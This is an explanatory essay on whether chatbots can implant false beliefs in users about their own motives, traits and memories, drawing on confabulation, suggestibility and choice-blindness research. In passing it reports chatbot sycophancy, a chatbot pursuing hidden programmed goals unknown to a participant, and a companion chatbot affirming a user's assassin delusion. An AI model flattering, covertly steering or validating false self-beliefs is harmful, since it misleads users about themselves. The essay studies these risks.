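# Can Conversational AI Implant False Self-Knowledge in the People It Talks With?

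## What false self-knowledge is and how researchers can tell

Self-knowledge is true and well-founded belief about one's own motives, traits, values, feelings or past. False self-knowledge is a false belief about oneself that feels like knowledge. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how people form false beliefs about themselves, mostly when they reflect alone or talk with other people. People now also ask chatbots about the reasons for their own feelings, choices and behavior. Whether such a conversation can leave someone with a confident false belief about themselves is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because researchers need some way to find out what was true of the person.

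Only some self-knowledge is at risk. The philosopher Quassim Cassam (2015) contrasts trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, with substantial self-knowledge, which covers your character, emotions, values and why you hold your attitudes. The difference is one of degree, but substantial self-knowledge is harder to get and matters more. It is also the kind people ask chatbots about.

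### An example

Suppose a woman named Dana turns down a promotion. A few weeks later, she asks a chatbot why she did it. She says the job was good, her partner was baffled, and, in passing, that her father spent thirty years in the same junior post. In its reply, the chatbot says this sounds like a fear of outdoing her father. A week later, Dana tells her friends as fact that she refused the job because she was afraid of outdoing him.

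Her new belief is about a motive, meaning what actually led her to act. She could easily form related beliefs, such as that she shrinks from success (a trait), that family loyalty matters more to her than a career (a value), that she felt guilty when she read the offer (a feeling), or that her father once went silent when she won a school prize (a past event).

Different evidence would correct each of these. A brother who was in the room can contradict the story about the prize. For traits, *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* holds that there is an objective truth, which researchers approach by checking whether a person's self-description agrees with other people's, whether those other people agree among themselves, and whether the judgment predicts behaviour. For values and feelings, the main evidence is Dana's own word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia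 of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers do not generally accept that any practical measure of attitudes overrides what people report about themselves. A belief about values can also make itself true. If Dana starts putting her family first because of the conversation, she has changed, and her belief about her values is now correct. The conversation can't change her motive for refusing in the same way, because she had already refused.

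### What may have gone on in the conversation

Introspection means looking inward to find out what one thinks, feels or wants. Philosophers use the word more narrowly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their sense covers only current or very recent mental states, so thinking about why you left a relationship last month doesn't count. Answering Dana's question doesn't count either. She can notice what she feels today when she imagines the job, but she has to reconstruct her motive from memory and general ideas about why people refuse promotions.

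Such a reconstruction may turn into confabulation, which is sincerely giving a made-up explanation that isn't drawn from the real cause. Shoppers in a famous study by Nisbett and Wilson seemed to do this when they cited quality to explain their choice among identical stockings. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) defines confabulation by its poor grounds rather than its falsehood, since a person with no access to the cause can still guess it by luck. Confabulators usually know what they chose but are wrong about why, and they often go on to form other ill-grounded beliefs that fit the explanation. Bortolotti also points out that someone who asks "why did you choose that?" may want the cause of the choice or a good reason for it. If Dana had told her friends that the hours were terrible, she might only have been defending her decision.

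But Dana took the explanation from a reply instead of making it up herself, which makes this a matter of suggestion. Biondi, Mazza and colleagues (2020), in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, quote a 1919 definition of suggestion as communication that leads someone to accept a proposition with conviction but without logically adequate grounds. Suggestibility is how readily a person does so. It differs from compliance, which *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* describes as going along with a proposition for some immediate gain, such as avoiding a quarrel. A compliant person may agree with a proposition without believing it. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* sets out a standard model of police interviews, in which people accept a suggestion only if they are uncertain, trust the questioner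 and expect to be able to answer. Dana plausibly met all three conditions, but they are not enough, since anyone who meets them can still answer "I don't know".

The story about the school prize could involve either a false memory or a false belief. Dana has a false memory if she can picture her father's face in a scene that never took place, and a false belief if she only feels sure that the scene must have happened, without recollecting it. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025) note in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* that people firmly believe in their own first birthday party without remembering it. They add that false beliefs are easier to create than false recollections, and that someone who starts with a false belief may later build a recollection from general expectations and details of other episodes.

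The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces a reply by repeatedly calculating which piece of text should come next. The calculation depends on the conversation so far, patterns the model learned from enormous amounts of writing, and later training on which replies people prefer. The model has no access to Dana's motives, only to what she typed and any notes or earlier chats the service supplies, so any motive in the reply is a guess at what would fit someone who writes such things.

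Those notes may contain guesses. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), written profiles of the participants guided a chatbot called Day. One profile described its subject as having "deep-seated guilt" and attributed the person's self-sacrifice to a wish to be good and responsible. One participant had "no clue" that Day had programmed goals and learned about them only afterwards.

Training on preferred replies is one source of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), on feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness, reports that users typically underestimate this tendency. Dana's case is not a clear example of sycophancy, because she arrived without a theory and the one she got was hardly flattering. It would have been a clear example if she had typed "I think I was afraid of outdoing my father" and the AI had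 warmly agreed.

Demand effects, in which participants answer as they think the experimenter wants, are a problem for this research. *The Game Within the Game* distinguishes the cues that reveal a study's purpose, which can appear in the advertisement, instructions or tasks, from the influence those cues have on answers. It cites a meta-analysis in which that influence varied widely between studies. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* tested for it directly by revealing the hypothesis to experienced online participants, and found no sign that this altered their behaviour. That is reassuring about large online studies, but it would be a stretch to apply it to someone who rates her own character minutes after a chatbot has described it to her.

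### Motives leave no record

An email confirms that Dana refused, but no one can look up her motive. A claim about a motive is partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether Dana would have said yes if her father had been a chief executive. Nobody can rerun her decision with that one fact changed. Asking her more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because her report is what is in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) calls this a problem of calibration. To learn when introspection is reliable, researchers have to use introspection and compare the results with other evidence, and they disagree about how much weight that evidence deserves.

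The same entry describes a case much like Dana's. Kate trusts her therapist and believes him when he tells her that she resents her mother, but he is mistaken. The example shows that people can hold false beliefs about their own attitudes, but only because its inventor stipulates that Kate feels no resentment. We could likewise stipulate that Dana refused because of a ninety-minute commute, but in a real case researchers aren't given the true reason.

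People's accounts of their choices look more accurate when they make the same kind of choice many times. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants choose 100 times between two options that differed on nine attributes, such as the size of a rental home or the traffic nearby. The researchers used a computational model to estimate from the choices how much each attribute had mattered to each person, then compared the estimates with what the person said had mattered. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which made an accurate report easy, but the averages fell only slightly without them. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy did worse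 than the person. So people can know a fair amount about why they choose. But the method needs repeated choices, so it can't test Dana's explanation for refusing a promotion, which happened only once.

### Four ways to get ground truth

Ground truth is an independent record of the facts that researchers can check a person's belief against. They can't find such a record for most motives, so they set up situations that produce one.

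One way researchers can detect false self-knowledge is to secretly replace a participant's answer. A participant picks one of two photographs, and the experimenter uses sleight of hand to present the other as the chosen one, then asks for the reasons. Failing to notice the swap is called choice blindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a man who said he had picked a face because he loved blondes, when he had picked a dark-haired woman. The record of his original choice proves that the reason he gave cannot have produced it. This is unusually strong evidence because it concerns an individual rather than an average, but it doesn't reveal why he liked the dark-haired woman. Also, a participant who notices the swap but says nothing out of politeness will look just like one who was fooled.

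Researchers can also expose groups to different influences and compare their responses. In a 1977 experiment described in the same encyclopedia entry, participants judged a supposed job applicant, and only some of them heard that they would later meet the applicant. This strongly affected how flexible they judged the applicant to be, yet they denied that it had. They also said that a spilled cup of coffee had affected how sympathetic the applicant seemed, which it had not. If researchers assign the information at random, the comparison shows what influenced the group, but not whether any one member was influenced.

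Newell and Shanks raise a more basic objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, where they separate the immediate causes of a decision from distant ones. Suppose your mother told you as a child that spinach is a good source of iron, you now believe that it is healthy, and you order it. If you explain the order by its healthiness without mentioning your mother, you have made no mistake. Likewise, Dana may have refused because she expected managers to be lonely, an idea she picked up decades ago from watching her father's boss. If she then denied that her father's working life had anything to do with it, she would still be right about the immediate cause. Newell and Shanks set four requirements for testing whether people know what influenced them. The test should respond only to things that also affect the behaviour, ask about information relevant to the decision, take place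 during the decision or straight after it, and give people the cues they need to remember. A question to a chatbot several weeks later does not meet the timing requirement.

Researchers who study beliefs about traits and abilities often give participants a test and then an invented result that has nothing to do with their answers. Any movement towards the result then comes from the feedback and not from insight, although an invented description can still happen to be true of the person who gets it. Giving opposite results to similar groups helps, because both cannot be right. What this design proves also depends on what the researchers measure afterwards. Zhang and colleagues told some of their 622 participants that they tended to remember things that had not happened, and others that they tended to forget things that had. In a later test, the first group grew more cautious about calling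 a picture familiar and the second group less cautious. But the participants' ratings of their own memory did not clearly show the change in self-belief that was supposed to explain this behaviour.

The most direct method is to keep a recording of the event, such as a video, a transcript or a fixed text. Biondi and colleagues read their participants a story of 180 words and then asked 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. They then told the participants that they had done badly and asked all the questions again. Because the story never changed, the researchers could count how often participants accepted a false suggestion and how often they changed an answer after criticism. A recording can settle what happened down to single details, but only for outward events. A camera in Dana's kitchen would have caught her typing her refusal, but not her reasons for it. Similarly, a saved chat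 log preserves the suggestion word for word, so researchers can use it to find where an idea entered the conversation, but not to determine whether the idea was true.

### When a belief counts as implanted

A conversation has implanted a belief in someone if the belief is false, the person did not hold it before, the conversation caused it, the person holds it with confidence, and it lasts. Researchers can check all five conditions in only a few studies or cases.

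To show that a belief is false, researchers need one of the sources of ground truth above. To show that it was absent at first, they need a measurement from before the conversation. This is hard to get, because asking Dana whether she fears outdoing her father would itself put the idea in her head. Researchers avoid this by burying the question among many others or by asking something open-ended. To show that the conversation caused the belief, they need a comparison group that had a different conversation or none. The order of events isn't enough, because Dana may have heard the same theory from her sister in the week between the chat and the dinner with her friends.

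Confidence matters because people often only partly accept a suggestion. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review of experiments that suggested invented childhood events to students, reports that 47% on average responded to the suggestion in some way. The figure dropped to 15% under stricter definitions of a memory, and many participants doubted what they seemed to remember. *Unringing the bell* notes that most coding schemes now count a false memory only if the person both recollects the event and believes in it, which excludes mere acceptance. Researchers have no agreed threshold for how long a belief must last, but it should at least outlast the session, so that politeness towards the experimenter can't explain it.

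A study can meet some of these tests without addressing the others. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared two conditions and reports lasting shifts in participants' judgments of how immoral the acts in short stories were and how much punishment was fitting. These results bear on whether the chatbot caused a change and whether the change lasted, but not on whether participants came to believe something false about themselves. A participant who now judges an act more harshly, and says so, is describing her present view correctly. Researchers need separate evidence that a belief changed, that the AI changed it, and that the new belief is false.

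Implanting a belief also differs from strengthening one that the person already held. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, describes two risks that roughly match this distinction. Users may defer to a chatbot's interpretation of their lives because it seems impartial, and could adopt a new belief as a result. Or they may have too much control, steering a compliant system until it validates the story they prefer. Her example of the second risk is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed that he was a trained assassin, and his companion chatbot's replies affirmed this belief. On Osler's account, the belief was his own, and the chatbot failed to challenge it.

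Strengthening a suspicion can do as much damage as implanting a belief, because a conviction may change how someone lives, while a passing suspicion seldom does. But strengthening and implanting need different evidence and probably different safeguards, and they are easy to confuse from outside. If Dana had wondered in her diary the year before whether she was holding back for her father's sake, the chatbot would have implanted nothing, yet her friends would have heard exactly the same sentence from her.

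## Theories of how people know their own motives

Dana's friends would probably believe her explanation of why she refused the job, because people normally treat one another as the authority on their own motives. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how far anyone deserves that trust. If Dana can directly observe the cause of her decision, a wrong suggestion should have little effect on her, but if she has to infer the cause, someone else, including a chatbot, can influence her conclusion. Most of the theories predate chatbots, so their implications for chatbots are predictions that still need testing.

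### Borrowed explanations

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

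Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by consulting a memory of how they made it. They base these judgments on theories they mostly share with the people around them. For example, a fine knit seems a more plausible reason to like stockings than their position on a table. Such theories are often right, so the explanations often are too, but people reach correct and mistaken explanations in the same way. A guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

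If so, a stranger should be able to explain someone's judgment about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Bellows tested this in the job-applicant experiment with the spilled coffee. They varied five details about the applicant, and participants rated how much each detail had affected four of their judgments about her. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such details would affect someone. The correlations between their guesses and the participants' reports ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were accurate about judgments of intelligence, where the culture has clear rules about what counts. The participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did no better.

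A chatbot is in much the same position as those observers, except that it has learned from an enormous number of explanations of why people turn down promotions. On this theory, Dana's main advantage over it is her private knowledge of facts such as what she was paying attention to and how she has reacted before. These facts can help her reject an explanation, as the party guest could have done if he had remembered an enemy by the door. But nothing she remembers conflicts with the explanation that she was afraid of outdoing her father, and she is least able to reject explanations that her memories neither support nor contradict.

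Nisbett and Wilson also suggest that people will feel confident in their explanations when there are few candidate causes and these are salient, plausible and familiar from past cases, whether or not they had any influence. A reply that offers one vivid cause meets most of these conditions. Delay should make explanations less accurate, because people forget the real influences and their explanations become more stereotyped. People also expect large effects to have large causes. Insomniacs in one study blamed stress or neurosis and overlooked overheated rooms and smoking before bed. For the same reason, Dana might find her father a more satisfying explanation than a long commute.

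A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier comes closer to showing how an outsider can influence people's explanations of their own thinking. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Maier first gave some participants a plausible but useless cue by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that this cue had helped and that the real hint had not, though Maier never told them that the cue was the cause. A chatbot can offer an explicit explanation of a person's decision, but it does so after the decision, whereas Maier gave his cue before people found the solution.

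### Learning about oneself from one's own behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem applied a similar idea to attitudes. According to his self-perception theory, when people's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they infer their attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an onlooker would. Someone who notices that she has stayed late all week without being asked may conclude that she likes the project. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) summarises Bem as holding that an attitude may not exist until someone asks about it. If so, some answers about oneself are neither discoveries nor mistakes when first given, because the attitude did not exist before the question.

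On Bem's account, an interpreter could influence people by choosing which of their actions they think about. If a chatbot reminded Dana that she once let a colleague present her work and that she never applied for a team-lead post, she could draw a false conclusion even if both facts were true. She could also draw conclusions from her own messages, since writing them is behaviour too. After typing three paragraphs about her father, she might infer that she believes he explains her actions.

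People may not notice when their own views change. Bem and McConnell had participants write an essay against their own opinion, which tends to shift the opinions of people who feel they chose to write it. They then asked what the participants had thought a week earlier. The control group remembered correctly. Those whose opinions had shifted said they had held their new opinion all along. So users who sincerely say a chatbot didn't change how they see themselves could be wrong.

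The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) argues in *How we know our own minds* that people learn about their own attitudes with the same ability they use to read other people's minds. Carruthers (2011) later allows that people have extra evidence about themselves, such as their inner speech and mental images, but holds that they still have to interpret it. He goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, who granted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Carruthers thinks that this knowledge comes from interpretation too.

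Carruthers's main example is a type of essay experiment in which students who oppose higher tuition fees write in favour of them. Those who believe they chose freely to write the essay later report weaker opposition. But if the researchers first ask how important the issue is, the students say it matters little and oppose higher fees as strongly as before. They use whichever way of feeling better comes first. Carruthers argues that they can't have direct access to their real opinion, because if they did, they would know they were lying and feel worse.

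This suggests that people may accept an account of themselves because it brings relief. If Dana feels bad about baffling her partner, she may find an old fear of outdoing her father easier to live with than not having thought the decision through, even though the fear doesn't flatter her. The order of suggestions could matter too, since the first comforting one would remove the discomfort that might have led her to consider another.

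Carruthers also explains why people don't notice that they are interpreting. He proposes that the mind-reading system uses a shortcut, treating anyone who thinks she is in a mental state as being in it. When people listen to others, they slow down if the meaning is doubtful or the speaker might be hiding something. They almost never do this with their own speech, so they accept the first interpretation. A user might therefore scrutinize a chatbot's suggestion more when she reads it than after she has repeated it in her own words. The essay experiments don't test this, but researchers could by comparing users who restate a chatbot's explanation with users who only read it.

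One philosopher replying to Carruthers objected that people can be wrong about themselves and still know themselves better than they know others. Defenders of privileged access had always accepted that people sometimes deceive themselves. Other philosophers hold that people sometimes know their thoughts directly and sometimes interpret themselves. Carruthers answers that nobody has given a principled account of when each happens, and that people make up explanations even about ordinary thoughts they should have been attending to. It is fair to ask for such an account, but the lack of one so far doesn't prove that direct access never occurs. The dispute matters less for Dana, because she is asking what caused a decision several weeks ago.

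### Why people trust what they find inside

*The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes how people trust their own introspection more than its accuracy warrants. They give less weight to other people's introspections, and they tend to overlook their own behaviour while paying close attention to everyone else's.

Pronin and Kugler demonstrated this with a supposed test of social intelligence. They told all the test-takers that they had done badly, then asked them how valid the test was and whether their low score had biased that judgment. Observers saw each test-taker's score and judgment of the test. The more harshly a test-taker judged the test, the more biased the observers thought that person was (a correlation of 0.48). The test-takers' views of their own bias had little to do with how harsh they had been (0.17). Half the observers also heard recordings of the test-takers thinking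 aloud, but this made no difference to their ratings of bias. With only 27 test-takers, the lower correlation is imprecise, and the true figure could be as high as the observers'. A second experiment, in which people compared themselves with the average on various traits, gave a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people themselves.

These results give some reason to expect people to resist a chatbot's suggestions about their motives. People treat not feeling a motive as evidence that they don't have it, so if Dana notices no fear, she may dismiss the suggestion that fear motivated her, even if it is correct. But a chatbot could also ask her to imagine telling her father about the job and notice what she feels. Almost anyone might feel guilty doing this. Dana would be right about what she feels now, but could mistake it for evidence about a decision she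 made weeks ago.

Another of Pronin's experiments suggests that a passing remark can change how people interpret a feeling. Students at an elite American university read about a plan to deduct 20% from the admission scores of applicants from the Northeast. Students from the Northeast found the plan irritating and took their irritation as a sign that they were biased. The experimenter had printed the materials on purple paper and told some students that others had found the colour annoying. Northeasterners who heard this rated themselves as less biased than those who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the result needs replication. But the experiment is unusually close to the question about chatbots, because an outsider supplied a false explanation of a real feeling and people seem to have used it.

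Pronin and Kugler also had students read an article about the limits of introspection. Afterwards, these students no longer saw themselves as less prone to bias than their classmates, while a control group still did. Learning about these limits can apparently make people more modest, but it might not protect them from a chatbot. Someone who has just learned to distrust her own view of her motives could become more willing to accept the chatbot's view.

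### What the critics dispute

In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the two had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. Without a definition, it is hard to know what would count against the claim, because any correct report might turn out to be about something else. Smith and Miller also criticised the statistics. When they reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that participants had access to what had influenced them. The original correlations are also easy to overread, because each compares just five averages, one for each detail about the applicant, and an average can hide individuals who knew exactly what had swayed them. Smith and Miller wanted researchers to ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they have it at all.

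Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they were paying attention to, particularly if they say it aloud at the time or soon afterwards. Errors arise when researchers ask people about something they never attended to, because people then have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon said that motives and reasons may not be available directly, or at all.

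They also explain why the form of an answer matters. Someone who merely agrees that she used subgoals to solve a problem could be guessing. But if she immediately describes a specific subgoal that fits the other evidence about how she solved it, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers the subgoal. By the same reasoning, Dana's "yes" to "Were you afraid of outdoing him?" would be weak evidence. She would give stronger evidence if, before anyone mentioned fear, she recalled thinking of her father's face while she typed the refusal. A chatbot that proposes the motive first makes such evidence harder to get.

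*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the stockings study, adds the objection that researchers have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper who chose the last pair because its knit seemed finer describes her deliberation correctly when she says so, even if the pair's position produced that impression. This argument is close to Newell and Shanks's distinction between immediate and distant causes, and it makes the stockings study weaker evidence of confabulation than its fame suggests.

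The laboratory cases are also unusual. Few people care which of four identical pairs of stockings they choose, whereas Dana probably thought about the promotion for days. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although they say their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also concede that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that people are often right about obvious causes, such as why they dislike a stranger who has just hit them. We therefore can't use their studies to estimate how often people misunderstand the motives behind important decisions.

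Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Participants in Morris and colleagues' study of repeated choices passed that test, which is good evidence against the claim that people have no special insight into why they choose. Ericsson and Simon would still expect people to rely on inference when they explain a single decision weeks later.

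Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued its work. Their experiments on choice blindness were partly an attempt to continue that work.

### Descriptions that people live up to

Most of the theories so far treat a statement about oneself as a report that is either accurate or not. Some philosophers think this is incomplete, because such statements can also change the motives they describe. A parent who tells a child "you're a kind girl, you want to share" is partly trying to make it true. Philosophers call this mindshaping, in contrast to mindreading, and several have argued that people also do it to themselves.

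*Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) discusses Richard Moran's view that people have authority over their beliefs because it is up to them to make up their minds. If you ask me whether I believe it will rain, I think about the weather, not about myself. Applied to values, this means that a person finds out whether she puts family before career by considering what each is worth. If a chatbot tells her that she values family more and she accepts this as information about herself, she has skipped the weighing that would have given her authority.

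Strijbos and de Bruin doubt that making up one's mind is enough. They describe a parent who repeatedly and sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than a promotion, but keeps working late until the parent's spouse eventually stops listening. They prefer the view of Victoria McGeer, who emphasises whether people bring their words and actions into line. In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) compares this to chess, where players understand each other because they follow shared rules and correct each other when a move makes no sense. In her view, people can be wrong about themselves quite often and still keep their authority if they respond to correction by changing what they say or do.

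Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a shopper who confabulates, wrongly saying that she chose her stockings for their knit. The idea stays with her, and from then on she buys only that knit and recommends it to friends. By acting on her claim to prefer it, she has made the claim true. They are tempted to say that she already held this preference during the study, though they concede that the position of the stockings caused it.

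The promotion example shows the limits of this defence. Suppose Dana turned down the job because of the commute, and that after the conversation she declines two more promotions for fear of outdoing her father and spends her weekends with him. She may now value family above her career. The claim that she shrinks from success has become true of her recent behaviour, though it may still be false of the years before. But her explanation of the first refusal is still false.

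Dana's later behaviour can make the false explanation more convincing, however. Her friends now see her repeatedly turning down promotions because of her father, and they will naturally explain the first refusal the same way. So will Dana, if Bem is right that people learn about themselves from what they do. A researcher who met her only now and compared her story with her behaviour would find that they matched. Agreement between self-description and behaviour is good evidence of self-knowledge only if the behaviour came before the description or would have happened without it.

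### Chatbots and the stories people tell about themselves

Osler's *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, published in December 2025, brings chatbots into this debate. She distinguishes between facts about oneself, interpretations of those facts, and self-narratives, the stories people build about who they are and who they are becoming. People have always developed these stories in conversation, where listeners shape them by asking about some details and ignoring others. Osler calls chatbots "quasi-others" because users respond to them much as they would to a person, despite knowing that they aren't people. If a user tells a chatbot about a difficult day at work and it replies that she was brave, it offers an interpretation she might not have reached herself. No recording of the day could show that "brave" was false, but the word may still change what she later says about her character.

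Osler warns that chatbots seem neutral but carry the social prejudices in their training data, including assumptions about which lives are normal. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain themselves better than an observer from a subculture with different ideas about what causes behavior. A chatbot that relies on majority assumptions would therefore be least accurate about people outside the majority. If Dana came from a community where adult children usually stay close to home, the explanation "fear of outdoing her father" could present an ordinary preference as a psychological problem.

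Osler's worry that users will defer to chatbots draws on what Eleanor Byrne calls narrative deference, where one person takes authority over how to tell an experience central to another's life. Byrne's idea fits cases such as memory loss, in which a relative may have to say what happened. Osler accepts that a chatbot can't do this, since it wasn't there, so she worries about users deferring to its interpretations. She also borrows C. Thi Nguyen's point that a pleasant feeling of clarity can persuade people they have understood something and stop them inquiring further. She applies it to step counts and other tracking data, but a one-sentence explanation of a puzzling decision could well have the same effect.

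Osler argues from examples and other philosophers' work, so she identifies ways chatbots could mislead people about themselves but doesn't measure how often they do. Her comparison with human listeners is still useful. She says her sister would agree if she called herself a bossy older sister and might raise an eyebrow if she claimed to be a quiet one. McGeer thinks people depend on this sort of correction, but it requires someone who has seen how they behave, and Dana's chatbot had never seen her at work or with her father.

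## Choice blindness experiments

Someone who has watched a person's behaviour can correct that person's mistakes about themselves, but can also mislead them about what they did. In choice blindness experiments, researchers mislead participants by secretly swapping their choices or answers before asking them to explain them.

### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Each participant had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look. The experimenter always rigged the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs.

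Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes how the experimenter switched the photographs. Each visible photograph had a black back, and the experimenter hid a red-backed photograph of the other woman behind it. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs face down on a black tabletop and slid the red-backed one across. The black-backed one stayed behind, almost invisible against the table, until the experimenter swept it away. The participant picked up a photograph of the woman he had just rejected, and the experimenter asked why he had chosen her.

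Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them (13%) at once, counting any sign that something seemed wrong. The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions, ending with a full explanation of the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped faces. Counting these late claims, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. It made no difference whether the two women looked alike. People with unlimited time noticed more, but still no more than 27% of the swaps at once, even when the faces were dissimilar.

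Before revealing the trick, the researchers described it as a hypothetical experiment and asked participants whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed all three swaps, 84% said they would.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson and colleagues compared the explanations people gave after a swap with those they gave for their real choices. Raters who didn't know which explanations were which found no evidence that people said "I don't know" or laughed nervously more often after a swap, or that their answers were shorter, vaguer or less confident. People did question their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of their explanations.

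The researchers then looked for details in the participants' explanations that matched only one of the two faces. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none, so earrings can't have been his reason. Other explanations matched only the original choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the woman because of her smile, so some trace of the participant's real reason had apparently survived the swap. A remark like "she has a nice face" could describe either woman. To avoid disputable classifications, the researchers counted a detail as specific to one face only when all three raters agreed.

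Since the two sets of explanations are so similar, people may also be making up the reasons they give for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues raise this as a "radical reading" of their results. But the similarity is weak evidence for it, because people can sound equally fluent whether they remember a reason or invent one. The researchers also couldn't tell which explanations of real choices were true and which were invented.

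The participants mistakenly but reasonably believed they had chosen the face on the card, because the experimenter had just handed it to them as their choice, and almost nobody swaps such things outside a laboratory. Their explanations went wrong because they started from false information about what they had chosen. The experiment therefore shows how people reason when someone has falsified the facts about their behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how well they understand choices that nobody has tampered with. Dana, by contrast, remembered correctly that she had refused the promotion, and the chatbot only interpreted her refusal. To copy the card trick, it would have had to tell her that she had called the job a bad one when she had called it good.

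### Moral opinions

Most people care little about strangers' faces, so the same group tried the method on opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated abstract principles and others rated issues then in the Swedish news. Several statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page, covering reversed versions. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back and exposed the reversed statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now saw their rating next to a statement that it should be permitted.

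The experimenter asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three were reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter first spelled out what each rating meant ("so you do agree that...?").

Just under half of the reversals were corrected, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. To find out whether they were only going along with the mistake, the researchers removed any mention of the ratings from the transcripts and asked three raters to judge which side each person was arguing for. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

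People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. Participants noticed more often when they had a strong opinion on the particular statement, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had given the most extreme answer possible.

These participants were wrong about what they had answered a few minutes earlier, but not necessarily about their values, since someone who argues sincerely for surveillance may have come to favour it. The original rating records only a participant's earlier answer, so it can't establish what they think after defending the opposite view.

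### Voting intentions

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried to shift people's voting intentions between left and right during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line and answered 12 questions on which the two coalitions disagreed. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person. A control group of 47 people kept their own answers.

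When asked to explain some of the altered answers, participants corrected 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards that camp, compared with 1.7 in the control group.

Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of these participants were willing to consider switching sides. That figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, so the false answers can't explain their openness. The evidence is clearer for the 10% who went from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other, and the 19% who went from a definite intention to being undecided. These are still large changes for a short conversation in which nobody argued for anything.

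But the effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish study to the 2015 presidential election. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people in Buenos Aires did not notice 60% of the altered answers, yet none of those who supported a candidate switched. Some said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, and others said the questions had not captured what they really believed. Many of the Swedes whose voting intentions didn't change had similarly cited their ideology or past votes.

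The Argentine researchers also ran the experiment online, and 3,106 people completed it. Participants missed 55% of the altered answers. At the end, whatever participants had answered, the website displayed a message saying that a complex algorithm had placed their opinions closer to the candidate they did not intend to vote for. The researchers added terms such as "machine learning" to make the message sound scientific. Only 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

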